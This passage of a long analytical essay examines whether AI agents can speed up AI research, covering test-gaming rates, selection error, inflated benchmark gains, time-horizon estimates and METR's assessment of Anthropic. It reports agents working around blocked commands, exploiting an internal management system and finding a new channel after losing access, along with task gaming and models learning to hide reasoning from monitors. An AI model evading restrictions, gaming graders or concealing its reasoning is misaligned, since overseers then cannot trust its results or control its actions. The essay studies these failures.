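
Agents also try to get around restrictions. When the developers of Alibaba's Qwen models blocked some uses of GitHub, the agents tried other commands. OpenAI's agents exploited an internal management system for more than two months before a crash in early July 2026 revealed it. OpenAI revoked their administrator access, repaired the flaws and continued training. Days later, the agents found a new way to communicate through the same system.

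Another remedy is to monitor the model's written reasoning. In Thaman's tests, 72% of gaming episodes included an explicit rationale, which often presented the gaming as a sensible way to save time. A monitor that reads only the reasoning would have missed the other 28%. Penalising whatever the monitor flags can also teach the model to hide its reasoning while it continues to game. The Qwen team found that penalties for specific patterns of activity reduced gaming but did not eliminate it.

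Telling models not to game tasks has had mixed results. On impossible coding problems, a prompt against gaming lowered Claude Mythos Preview's gaming rate from 37.5% to 20.0%, and Opus 4.6's from 45.0% to 37.5%. But on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, Opus 4.6 gamed more often with a similar prompt (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

Inoculation prompting instead means telling the model during training that gaming is acceptable in this case, so that it does not come to associate gaming with being malicious. In Anthropic's study, this was the most reliable way to prevent the wider misbehaviour. It also worked for Jose and Stastny, though they note that another team found no measurable benefit with different models.

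In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models gamed nearly every task when the training prompt invited them to, and almost none after the researchers removed the invitation. Inviting gaming during training, known as inoculation, therefore limits the side effects, but the model still learns nothing about engineering from a gamed attempt. Developers have to fix the grader to recover that training signal.

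### The best of many useless changes

Selection error, which can also mislead autoresearch, needs no dishonesty. It grows with the number of changes that the agent tries. Suppose that none of them has any effect and that seed noise gives each score a standard deviation σ of one percentage point. For *n* independent scores with normally distributed noise, the best score's expected lead over the true score is

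$$\mathbb{E}[\max] = \sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} z\,n\,\varphi(z)\,\Phi(z)^{n-1}\,dz$$

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the probability of a value below *z*. The last column of the table uses the simpler formula 1 − Φ(2)ⁿ.

| Useless changes tried | Expected gain of the best | Chance that at least one gains two points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 21% |
| 100 | 2.5 points | 90% |
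| 1,000 | 3.2 points | Nearly 100% |

A two-point gain is good evidence of a real improvement if the agent tried one change, but almost none if it tried 100. The inflation from keeping the best of many noisy scores grows slowly with the number of changes tried, so it matters most when the real gains are small.

In practice some changes do help. Suppose the true effects of 100 changes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, half the 1-point standard deviation of the noise. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1²), or about 1.12. On average, the best change scores about 2.8 points above the old recipe, and the agent reports that gain. Only 0.5² / (0.5² + 1²), or a fifth, of it is real on average, which is about 0.6 points.

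Rerunning the winning change removes the bias but does not help the agent choose a better one. Running all 100 changes four times each and comparing the averages would raise the winner's expected real gain from about 0.6 to 0.9 points, but it would require 300 extra runs.

Readers of published work can correct for selection only if they know how many attempts came before the reported one. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that carry out parts of research, most of them built on language models. Developers released the code for 83% of the systems, but released the seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. The paper warns that claims about a system may rest on a weak baseline or on a result chosen afterwards from many attempts.

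Ding and colleagues also looked at nine systems that used their own results to decide what to do next. Seven did little more than rerun experiments mechanically, and an eighth claimed to do more but had no outside check. The only one with external validation predates language-model agents. They conclude that such systems' claims are now harder to verify than to produce. The sample is small and covers only public systems. The people who classified the systems also agreed less often about result selection and autonomy than about what each system had released.

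### Inflated gains from training on checkable rewards

Tu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about training on checkable rewards. They accept that the method works, but they consider many reported gains in reasoning provisional because the comparisons were unfair.

Giving the trained model more tries than the original can raise its score substantially even if training did not improve the model. A model with a 30% chance of answering each question correctly on any try scores 30% with one try and 83% with five, if only one has to be correct.

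To see how much the evaluation matters, Tu and colleagues retested published models with the same number of tries and the same grader, and averaged the scores over 32 runs. The table shows some of the results on mathematics competitions.

| Model | Test | Published score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.7% | 30.9% |
| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.3% | 31.5% |
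| Polaris-7B | AIME 2024 | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.0% | 51.6% |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.3% | 85.7% |

The standardised score was lower in eight of the 14 published comparisons and higher in six, and the average drop across all 14 was only about two points. Noise and setup differences, as well as inflation, therefore affect the gap between the scores. The comparison covers only the trained models' scores, so it does not show how much of each improvement over the original model was real.

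A trained model can also raise its score by guessing more. On a test of factual knowledge, DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, while DeepSeek-R1, trained with reinforcement learning, left 81. On the questions both models answered, R1's accuracy was 34.6% and V3's was 27.5%, so part of R1's gain was real. After similar training, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 1,136 unanswered questions to 103, but its accuracy on the questions it answered both before and after fell from 12.5% to 10.0%. In research, an agent that guesses instead of admitting uncertainty can lead a team to pursue a false explanation.

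Scores can also rise because a model has memorised test questions. Given only the first 80% of each problem's text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 58% of the problems in MATH-500, an older test, and none in AIME 2025. The model had probably seen much of the older test during pretraining. Rerunning the evaluation would not reveal this, because memorised answers raise the score in every run.

Tu and colleagues propose that researchers making such claims should, at a minimum, give both models the same number of tries, use at least three seeds, report how often each model declines to answer, and include at least one test that shows no sign of memorisation.

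### Gains that depend on scale

A gain can hold up with every new random seed and still fail to help a larger model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures the gain from a new training method by the compute it saves. If the old method needs compute *C* to reach a given loss and the new one needs *C*/*f*, the gain is *f*.

Loss usually falls towards a minimum as a power of compute. Suppose that, above this minimum, the old method's loss is aC^−α and the new method's is bC^−β. Setting the two equal gives

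$$f(C) = \left(\frac{a}{b}\right)^{1/\beta} C^{\,1-\alpha/\beta}$$

If α and β are equal, the new method saves the same share of compute at every scale. If they differ, a small experiment can overstate or understate the savings at larger scales. When the exponent 1 − α/β is −0.1, a method that halves the compute needed in a small experiment saves nothing at 1,000 times the compute, and at a million times it needs twice as much as the old method. When the exponent is +0.2, a method that needs 11% more compute than the old one in a small experiment needs less than a third as much at 1,000 times the scale. An agent rewarded for the result of the small experiment would keep the first method and reject the second.

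By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language model pretraining 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed well-known innovations from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most of the innovations saved less than half of the compute. Together, they made training 7.9 times as efficient as training an LSTM, the kind of network language models used before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7 times, so an agent that combines the separately measured gains from its changes can overstate the total.

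The gain from replacing the LSTM with a transformer grew with scale, from a factor of 7.9 at a fairly easy target loss to 29 at a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute of 2023 gives a factor of 352, and the estimated total gain at that scale is about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the total comes from the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data.

The second of these changes corrected a real result that had failed to hold at larger scale. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI ran experiments to work out how to divide extra compute between a larger model and more data. Later work traced errors in their rule partly to the small models they had tested. The old rule and its 2022 replacement, known as Chinchilla scaling, are about equally efficient within the range of the 2020 experiments, but at 2023 levels of compute the new rule is about 3.7 times as efficient.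 Repeating the original experiments with new seeds would not have revealed the problem.

These estimates rest on a long extrapolation, since the largest transformer Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights. They did not test improvements in data or cover later progress in reinforcement learning. Even so, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain when they varied the difference between the LSTM's and the transformer's exponents by 25% in either direction.

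Small experiments are more reliable for ordinary refinements. A transformer without the main post-2017 improvements had nearly the same scaling exponent as a modern one, which suggests that most of these improvements help about equally across the range of scales tested. The changes Karpathy's agent found were also refinements, and they still helped on a model with twice as many layers.

The usual remedy is to test a change at several sizes and see whether the gain grows or shrinks, but measurement noise limits how far this trend can be extrapolated. Suppose a grader measures the logarithm of the gain at 1 and 10 units of compute, then extends a straight line to 10,000 units, with compute also on a log scale. The forecast is four times the second measurement minus three times the first. If the two measurements have independent errors of the same typical size, the forecast's typical error is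 √(4² + 3²) = 5 times as large.

### How much each failure slows research

Selection error is the easiest to manage. Rerunning the best few of 100 five-minute experiments with new seeds takes an hour or two on one GPU. A laboratory that skips this step will adopt some useless changes, but these will rarely do much harm, because selection inflates scores by only a few times the noise.

Gaming slows progress more. Engineers have to secure each environment, and researchers have to audit results that they would otherwise accept. One repair to a grader protects every later rollout, so the work per task can be small. But gaming increases on harder tasks, which a laboratory needs once its models have mastered the easy ones. This burden will shrink if the newest models' lower rates of gaming hold outside tests.

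The hardest problem to overcome is that gains in small experiments may not carry over to large models, because testing whether they do uses the compute that small experiments are meant to save. A run with a million times the compute of a five-minute experiment on one GPU takes about 9.5 GPU-years, far too much for a single reward. This matters little for a faster kernel, which a grader can time on the matrix sizes that the large model uses. It matters much more for new architectures and training methods, where most of the measured progress came from a few changes whose benefits grew with scale. Training on small experiments can make an agent very good at refining existing methods, but it gives the agent little practice in recognising changes that help more at larger scale.

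## Research work that has no quick measurement

Researchers use judgement to guess from a small experiment whether a change will help a much larger model. They also use it to decide which of two explanations to test, whether a surprising result deserves another week of work, and when to give up on a project.

Suppose a team has lowered its loss by half a percent by reordering the training data. The specific order may matter, or it may help only because it happens to put the cleanest text last, in which case any order that ends with clean text would work as well. The team considers both explanations equally likely.

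The agent could repeat the experiment on a larger model. If it expects a 90% chance of another gain under the first explanation and an 80% chance under the second, seeing a gain raises the probability of the first explanation only from 50% to 53%. It could instead keep the clean ending and shuffle everything before it. If the gain has a 90% chance of vanishing under the first explanation and a 20% chance under the second, seeing it vanish raises the probability of the first from 50% to 82%. The shuffled run is a much better experiment, but an agent rewarded for a low loss has no reason to choose it, because nobody expects shuffling to lower the loss.

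### Why outcome-based training reaches judgement poorly

Feedback on research judgement often comes late. OpenAI's 2020 rule for dividing compute between model size and data looked sound until its replacement appeared in 2022. A grader scoring research in 2021 would have rewarded researchers for following the old rule.

People also disagree about what counts as success. An experiment that rules out a popular idea may save a laboratory months of work, but one reviewer will call it a valuable negative result and another a failed project. A test suite can also be wrong, as the audits of software tasks found, but an engineer can usually determine whether it is by reading the code.

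Each example is expensive too, and says little. Suppose one researcher's month-long projects succeed 30% of the time and another's succeed 10% of the time. With the standard of evidence from the seed-noise example (80% power and a 5% risk of a false alarm), the number of projects needed from each researcher is

$$n = \frac{7.84\,(0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.1 \times 0.9)}{(0.3 - 0.1)^2} \approx 59$$

That is almost five years of projects, one after another, to detect a threefold difference in skill.

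Group-relative training also requires several attempts at the same task. For a choice of research direction, eight attempts would mean eight teams starting from the same point and pursuing different directions for months. Even if each project took only a month, 100 training updates would take more than eight years, however many teams worked in parallel.

### METR's November 2026 update

METR looked beyond its standard tasks partly because they could no longer measure the most capable models precisely. Most of the original tasks took human contractors eight hours or less, and even the expanded set was nearly saturated by early 2026, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few very long tasks, and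 METR had often guessed how long those would take a person instead of timing someone.

The update in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. According to Newsroom America, METR found that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. In the original plot, the time horizon doubled every four months, an eightfold increase in a year.

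METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this has not been tested.

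The update also included two tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models have improved at designing evaluations, however. METR rates newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier it rated models "clearly below the bar". If the bar marks competent work, this rating is compatible with the finding that no design was useful, since a competent evaluation may still duplicate an existing one or measure something nobody needs to know. The two verbal grades show progress, but they don't give a rate of improvement comparable to a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

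A developer could also train a model more easily to score arguments than to design evaluations. Once people have rated enough arguments, a program can check the model's scores against the human ratings. One dataset of rated conceptual arguments has already been published, and METR (2026) used it for one of the five tasks in its pre-release evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. But an expert has to read each new evaluation design to judge it. If developers start training on rated arguments, a higher score on the argument task would therefore be weak evidence that models had become better at designing research.

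Both tasks leave out much of what a research job involves. METR (2026) pointed out in January that all the tasks in its suite were self-contained, whereas most months-long human projects require collaboration. None of the tasks in the suite involved a continuing exchange with a person. The benchmark therefore could not show whether a model with a three-year time horizon would need frequent guidance from a manager on a three-year project, or none.

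### What OpenAI calls a research intern

OpenAI published accounts of how its researchers use agents in September and November 2026. In the first, it announced that it had met its goal of having an automated "research intern" by September. It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

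The definition leaves most of the judgement with people, who have to notice that a question is worth asking and turn it into a well-defined task before the intern can start. OpenAI also reports that agents still needed a lot of steering. Over the preceding six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

The figure of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday measures running time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts it to 24.8 hours of agent activity per eight hours of human work, counting parallel agents and the subagents they start. An hour spent on a dead end counts as much as an hour that produces a result. The ratio therefore shows how much researchers use agents, and a researcher with three agents does not have the output of four people.

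By mid-August, the median member of OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and members in the top tenth used more than $7,000. Several teams that held office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments saw attendance fall, and one stopped holding them. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown a lot.

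In its November account, OpenAI added measures of output, including lines of code changed, experiments run and an index of its models' capability. The amount of code and the number of experiments can both increase while researchers pursue the wrong questions. The capability index is closer to the purpose of the work, but it combines the effects of good judgement, good engineering and more compute.

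EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) also has better evidence on what agents can finish alone. It gives the rates at which they completed researchers' tasks without human intervention.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

These large gains in seven months, on work that researchers wanted done, are stronger evidence of progress in research engineering than in judgement. In the September account, an AI classifier decided whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This excludes many of the tasks that depend most on judgement, because a task like interpreting an odd result often lacks the clear outcome of one like repairing a data loader.

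Agents did much better at monitoring training runs (79%) than at writing inference code (25%), and ease of checking does not explain the gap. Part of the explanation may be that most runs are healthy. If eight runs in ten have no problems, an agent that always reports no problem will be right 80% of the time. An overall success rate therefore hardly measures the valuable skill, which is recognising the other two runs.

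### When researchers change what they delegate

Researchers choose which tasks to give to agents, and their choices change as the agents improve. The average success rate can therefore change even if the agents stay the same. If half of the tasks were monitoring and half were inference code, the two October rates would give an average of 52%. If inference code then rose to 70% of the tasks, the average would fall to 41%.

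The mix of tasks in OpenAI's data changed in ways that could have pushed the success rate in both directions. Researchers increasingly delegated longer and higher-level tasks, which probably lowered the rate and hid some of the agents' improvement. But monitoring also grew between January and August, which may have raised the rate because agents do well at it. Sorting tasks by estimated length only partly corrects for these changes, because a three-hour monitoring job and a three-hour coding job fall in the same band.

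METR had a related problem in a study of how much AI speeds up software developers. Some developers declined to take part, or withheld particular tasks, because they expected AI to help with that work and did not want to risk having to do it without AI. The results from the remaining tasks therefore probably understated the benefit.

A fairer measure would give each new model the same fixed sample of old requests, with the laboratory's code restored to its state when each request was made. This is similar to building software-repair tasks from past changes, but research requests seldom come with tests, so researchers would have to grade many results by hand. The sample would also slowly stop resembling current work.

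### Naam's argument about internal work

The writer Ramez Naam thinks benchmark horizons give a badly misleading picture of what agents can do inside a company. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares them with horizons he derives from internal data published by OpenAI and Google. He uses an 80% success rate, which is stricter than METR's usual 50%.

For the same models, the benchmark horizon is 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of rapid AI progress, implies horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's. The largest ratios come from a comparison with the best model available on September 1, whose benchmark horizon Naam estimates at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI, which works out to about 12 minutes. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew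 far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predict.

He attributes this to benchmark builders choosing tidy problems that a program can grade and leaving out the mess of real work. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found the same pattern, with its models doing worse on tasks from employees than on METR's original tasks.

Naam's choice of an 80% success rate strongly affects how fast progress appears. OpenAI's two rows of success rates allow a rough check of this effect. In March, the odds of success were 0.30 for the shorter tasks and half that for the longer ones. By October they were 0.85 and 0.54, so the extra length reduced the odds by a smaller proportion than before. The check assumes that each band represents its middle length on a logarithmic scale, and that the odds change by the same factor with every doubling of length.

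| Internal horizon (rough extrapolation) | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times |
| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

The horizon at 50% success doubles about every five months, slightly slower than METR's trend, while the horizon at 80% success hardly changes. The 80% figures are less certain because they extrapolate to tasks far shorter than those in either band. But the contrast suggests that agents are improving at long tasks faster than they are becoming reliable on short ones. The improvement at 50% helps researchers who can check the result and try again, but delegating without checking requires a success rate of 80% or more.

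Naam responds to three objections in an addendum. One is that his benchmark horizons are not direct measurements. He infers them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Horizons are uncertain even when METR measures them directly, as the factor of 2.3 shows. If OpenAI's benchmark horizon were overestimated by that factor, its ratio would fall from 33 to about 14. However, ErnestScribbler also found that counting people's failed attempts raises benchmark horizons by 28% to 47%, which would widen the gap.

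Equal ratios of time may also reflect unequal differences in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found almost no increase in difficulty between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. OpenAI's internal horizon of 12 minutes falls in the range where difficulty barely rises. If internal work follows the same pattern, a small improvement in ability could lengthen that horizon considerably, and the ratio of 33 overstates how much the models still need to improve.

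Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies Naam studied. This cannot explain the ratios of 33 and 41, which compare OpenAI's and Google's models with themselves. It could matter for conclusions about the whole industry, and outsiders have little data to settle it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model as still far from substituting for the company's research scientists and engineers.

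The objection about impossible tasks is the most damaging to the exact numbers. Benchmark designers remove tasks that nobody can complete, but real requests include searches for bugs that do not exist and plans that could never work. Suppose that 15% of requests are impossible. To succeed on 80% of all requests, an agent must then complete 94% of the possible ones, which raises the required odds of success on those from 4 to 1 to 16 to 1. If the odds halve with every doubling of task length, as they did between OpenAI's two bands in March, the agent reaches 16 to 1 only on tasks a quarter as long as those where it reaches 4 to 1. If 20% of requests were impossible, the agent would have to complete every possible one, and no task would be short enough to guarantee that.

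If the benchmark horizon is too long by a factor of 2.3 and 15% of requests are impossible, the ratio would fall from 33 to less than four. Both corrections are guesses, and the true ones may be smaller. Naam is probably right that internal horizons are shorter than benchmark horizons, since OpenAI's own comparison also suggests this, but ratios as large as his depend on choices about which reasonable people could disagree.

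The human times may not be comparable either. METR relied largely on contractors who were unfamiliar with the tasks, while OpenAI's tasks come from people who know the code and the reasons behind it. A job that takes one of those people an hour might take a contractor a day, so an agent that fails at it may have failed at what METR would count as a much longer task.

Such an agent may also have lacked information that only its colleagues had, such as why the team abandoned a similar idea. Giving agents access to old discussions and experiment logs could provide some of this information without any improvement in their judgement.

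### Whether judgement can get a grader

People who expect judgement to remain a bottleneck can point to METR's verdict on the evaluation designs, the frequent interventions at OpenAI and how little of what agents write is planning. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

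Others interpret the same year differently. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic as finding no observed bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. In January 2026, Cotra made a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of the year, but by early March she considered her software engineering forecasts much too conservative. That reassessment concerned software tasks with good graders, so it is weak evidence about work without them.

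The disagreement depends largely on whether developers can build graders for judgement. Past experiments are the most promising material, because a laboratory has already paid for them. A developer could give a model the description of an old experiment without its result, and ask for the probability *p* that the change lowered the loss. If *y* is 1 when it did and 0 when it did not, a suitable reward is

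$$r = 1 - (p - y)^2$$

A forecast of 70% scores 0.91 if the change worked and 0.51 if it failed. The formula also favors forecasts that match the true chance. When that chance is 60%, a forecast of 60% scores 0.76 on average, while a forecast of 100% scores 0.60. Each check takes a fraction of a second, and failed experiments are as useful as successful ones. The model can also make eight forecasts about the same experiment without anyone running it again.

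Published papers would be a poorer source of examples than internal records. Researchers seldom publish a new method that did worse than the old one, so a model could score well by always predicting that the new method won. The paper may also be in the model's pretraining data, in which case the model could reproduce the result from memory. Internal records mostly avoid both problems, provided that the experiments are more recent than the training data. But they cover only ideas that somebody thought worth testing, and they don't directly train a model to come up with better ideas than those.

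Rubrics, or written lists of criteria, can cover the design of an experiment. A second model could use one to check whether a proposal has a fair baseline, enough random seeds to detect the expected gain, and a result that would change what the team does next. Training on these scores would probably remove common mistakes. It would help much less with judging whether the question matters, because the reward would again depend on opinion. A model trained hard to raise its score may learn to write proposals that only look rigorous. The evaluation designs in METR's study show that a model can produce a complete design that experts have no use for.

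Researchers' interventions are another possible source of training data. Whenever a person stops an agent and redirects it, the record contains the decision they rejected and the one they preferred. With agents running for three times as many hours as people work, a large laboratory could collect many of these records. A model trained on them would learn to anticipate its supervisors, so it would need less steering but would also copy their mistakes. To find out whether the person or the agent was right, the laboratory would sometimes have to let the agent continue with the rejected decision and compare the results.

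Running many cheap experiments could also make some judgement about which ideas to test unnecessary. Suppose five of 100 ideas would work. A team that tests them in random order needs an average of about 17 experiments to find the first success. If a model reliably ranks all five in the top half of the list, the team needs about 8.5. With five-minute experiments on one GPU at $2 an hour, the better ranking saves about $1.40, so the team may as well test everything. With day-long experiments on 64 GPUs at the same hourly rate per GPU, it saves about $26,000.

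Good judgement is therefore most valuable where experiments are expensive, but these experiments also provide the fewest records to train on. A laboratory might have a huge number of small runs but only a handful of decisions about what to include in its largest models. Developers can probably train models to make frequent, inexpensive choices well, such as which learning rate to try next or which of ten ablations (runs with one component removed) to drop. Whether models can learn to make the rare, expensive choices depends largely on whether skill at predicting small experiments carries over to large ones, and small experiments are least informative about the methods with the greatest gains at scale.

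A laboratory could test this on its own history. It would take a model whose training text ends on a certain date, give it the internal records up to that date, and have it rank the ideas that the researchers were then considering for the next large run. A year after that date, results would be known for the ideas that went into large runs but not for the rejected ones. If the model ranked a rejected idea first, the laboratory would have to pay for a large experiment to find out whether the model or the researchers had been right.

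## From better research engineering to faster AI progress

Suppose agents take over all the programming in the project on data order, so that a week of coding takes an hour. The team still has to train models on the reordered data, which takes as long as before, and then work out what the result means. By Amdahl's law, the project speeds up much less than the coding does. The team can use the time it saves to test more ideas at once, but each test needs chips that other teams also want.

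### Labour, compute and harder ideas

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, proposed a simple model of this trade-off in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

$$\text{rate of software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45}$$

Software progress means better algorithms and training methods, which get more capability from the same amount of computing. *L* is labour and *C* is research compute, the computing power a laboratory spends on experiments. A labour uplift of 4 means that AI helps as much as if every employee did four hours of work in each hour, across meetings, thinking and coding. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the rate of progress. Doubling labour alone raises it by 46%.

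Models also improve because laboratories spend more compute on the large training runs that produce them. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to this training compute and two thirds to software. If AI assistance speeds up only the software part, that part has to run at 2.5 times its old rate for overall progress to double, since 2/3 × 2.5 + 1/3 = 2. With research compute unchanged, the labour this takes is

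$$L = 2.5^{1/0.55} \approx 5.3$$

times the old amount. If the laboratory also doubles its research compute, beyond whatever growth it had planned, the figure falls to

$$L = \left(\frac{2.5}{2^{0.45}}\right)^{1/0.55} \approx 3.0$$

The exponents are Greenblatt's guesses, and he also finds labour exponents of 0.3 or 0.7 somewhat plausible. The choice matters a great deal when compute is fixed.

| Exponent on labour | Exponent on compute | Labour needed, compute unchanged | Labour needed, compute doubled |
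|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 21 times | 4.2 times |
| 0.55 | 0.45 | 5.3 times | 3.0 times |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 3.7 times | 2.8 times |

In the formula, extra labour can also make up for missing compute without limit. In practice, researchers may reach a point where they are getting all they can from their chips and more labour adds almost nothing. Greenblatt trusts the formula only for increases of less than about 30 times.

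It leaves out a further problem, which is that ideas get harder to find. Economists usually represent this by dividing by a term that grows with past progress:

$$g = k\,\frac{L^{0.55}\,C^{0.45}}{A^{\beta}}$$

Here *A* is the software's current efficiency, *g* is its growth rate, and β sets how quickly further improvements become harder. Suppose that before AI helped much, a laboratory's staff grew by half and its research compute tripled each year, and that this was just enough to keep progress steady. The combined input then grew by a factor of 1.5^0.55 × 3^0.45, or about 2.05, each year, so the difficulty must also have roughly doubled each year.

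A labour uplift of 5.3 is enough to reach 2.5 times the pace but not to sustain it, because the laboratory then gets through two and a half years' worth of difficulty in one year. Its combined input has to grow each year by a factor of 2.05^2.5, or about six. If staff and compute keep growing as before, AI has to supply the rest of that growth, and the labour uplift must grow about sevenfold every year.

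### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether progress has sped up is METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time people worked on it from August 12 to October 29. METR held about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing the data.

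Brinsa (2026) adds in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models and the dates when most employees got access to them. METR did not ask to try these models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests for data.

Anthropic also had the right to redact anything that was not public. According to METR, the company removed most of the key evidence because the details could help other developers go faster. METR could disclose where a redaction mattered to a conclusion, and it kept control of its conclusions. Readers cannot check how METR weighed the hidden evidence, though seeing it would not necessarily settle the matter, since METR considered much of it open to several interpretations.

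Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published measurement is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the composite of many benchmarks that Naam used for his horizons.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
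| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team |
| Index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Index, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The confidence interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range comes largely from different assumptions about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed, and Brinsa notes that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

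Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was also relatively slow, which makes the later speedup look larger. However, the unreleased models make a lasting change in the trend more likely than a single jump. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the trend afterward. The unreleased models rule out that interpretation, and adding the latest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

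METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. By October 2026, METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup. On that estimate, if the pace doubled, it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

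METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

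The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought that they had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

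### An index made of checkable tasks

A benchmark needs answers that someone can score, so the index measures the kind of ability that outcome-based training improves most directly. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of METR's evidence involves tasks with clear answers, and that how far it applies to messier work is uncertain.

This weakens the estimate as a measure of research speed. If a laboratory moved a tenth of its training compute from predicting text to reinforcement learning on code and mathematics, its benchmark scores would probably start to rise faster even if its researchers worked no faster than before. Its total training compute would still grow at the old rate, so METR's finding about that growth does not by itself rule out such a shift.

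Epoch AI looked for a past acceleration in four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of one in three of them, including METR's time horizon. The best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for other models. Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering, made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Other curves fitted nearly as well on any single measure, and reasoning models are also newer and differ in other ways, so the fit does not prove that reinforcement learning caused the change.

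METR's baseline period began before the first of these models came out. Part of Anthropic's acceleration could therefore come directly from a training method that produces large benchmark gains, rather than from AI helping the researchers. METR's 80% estimate implies that this direct effect is now small, but Anthropic redacted the grounds for that estimate.

### What staff produce and what they report

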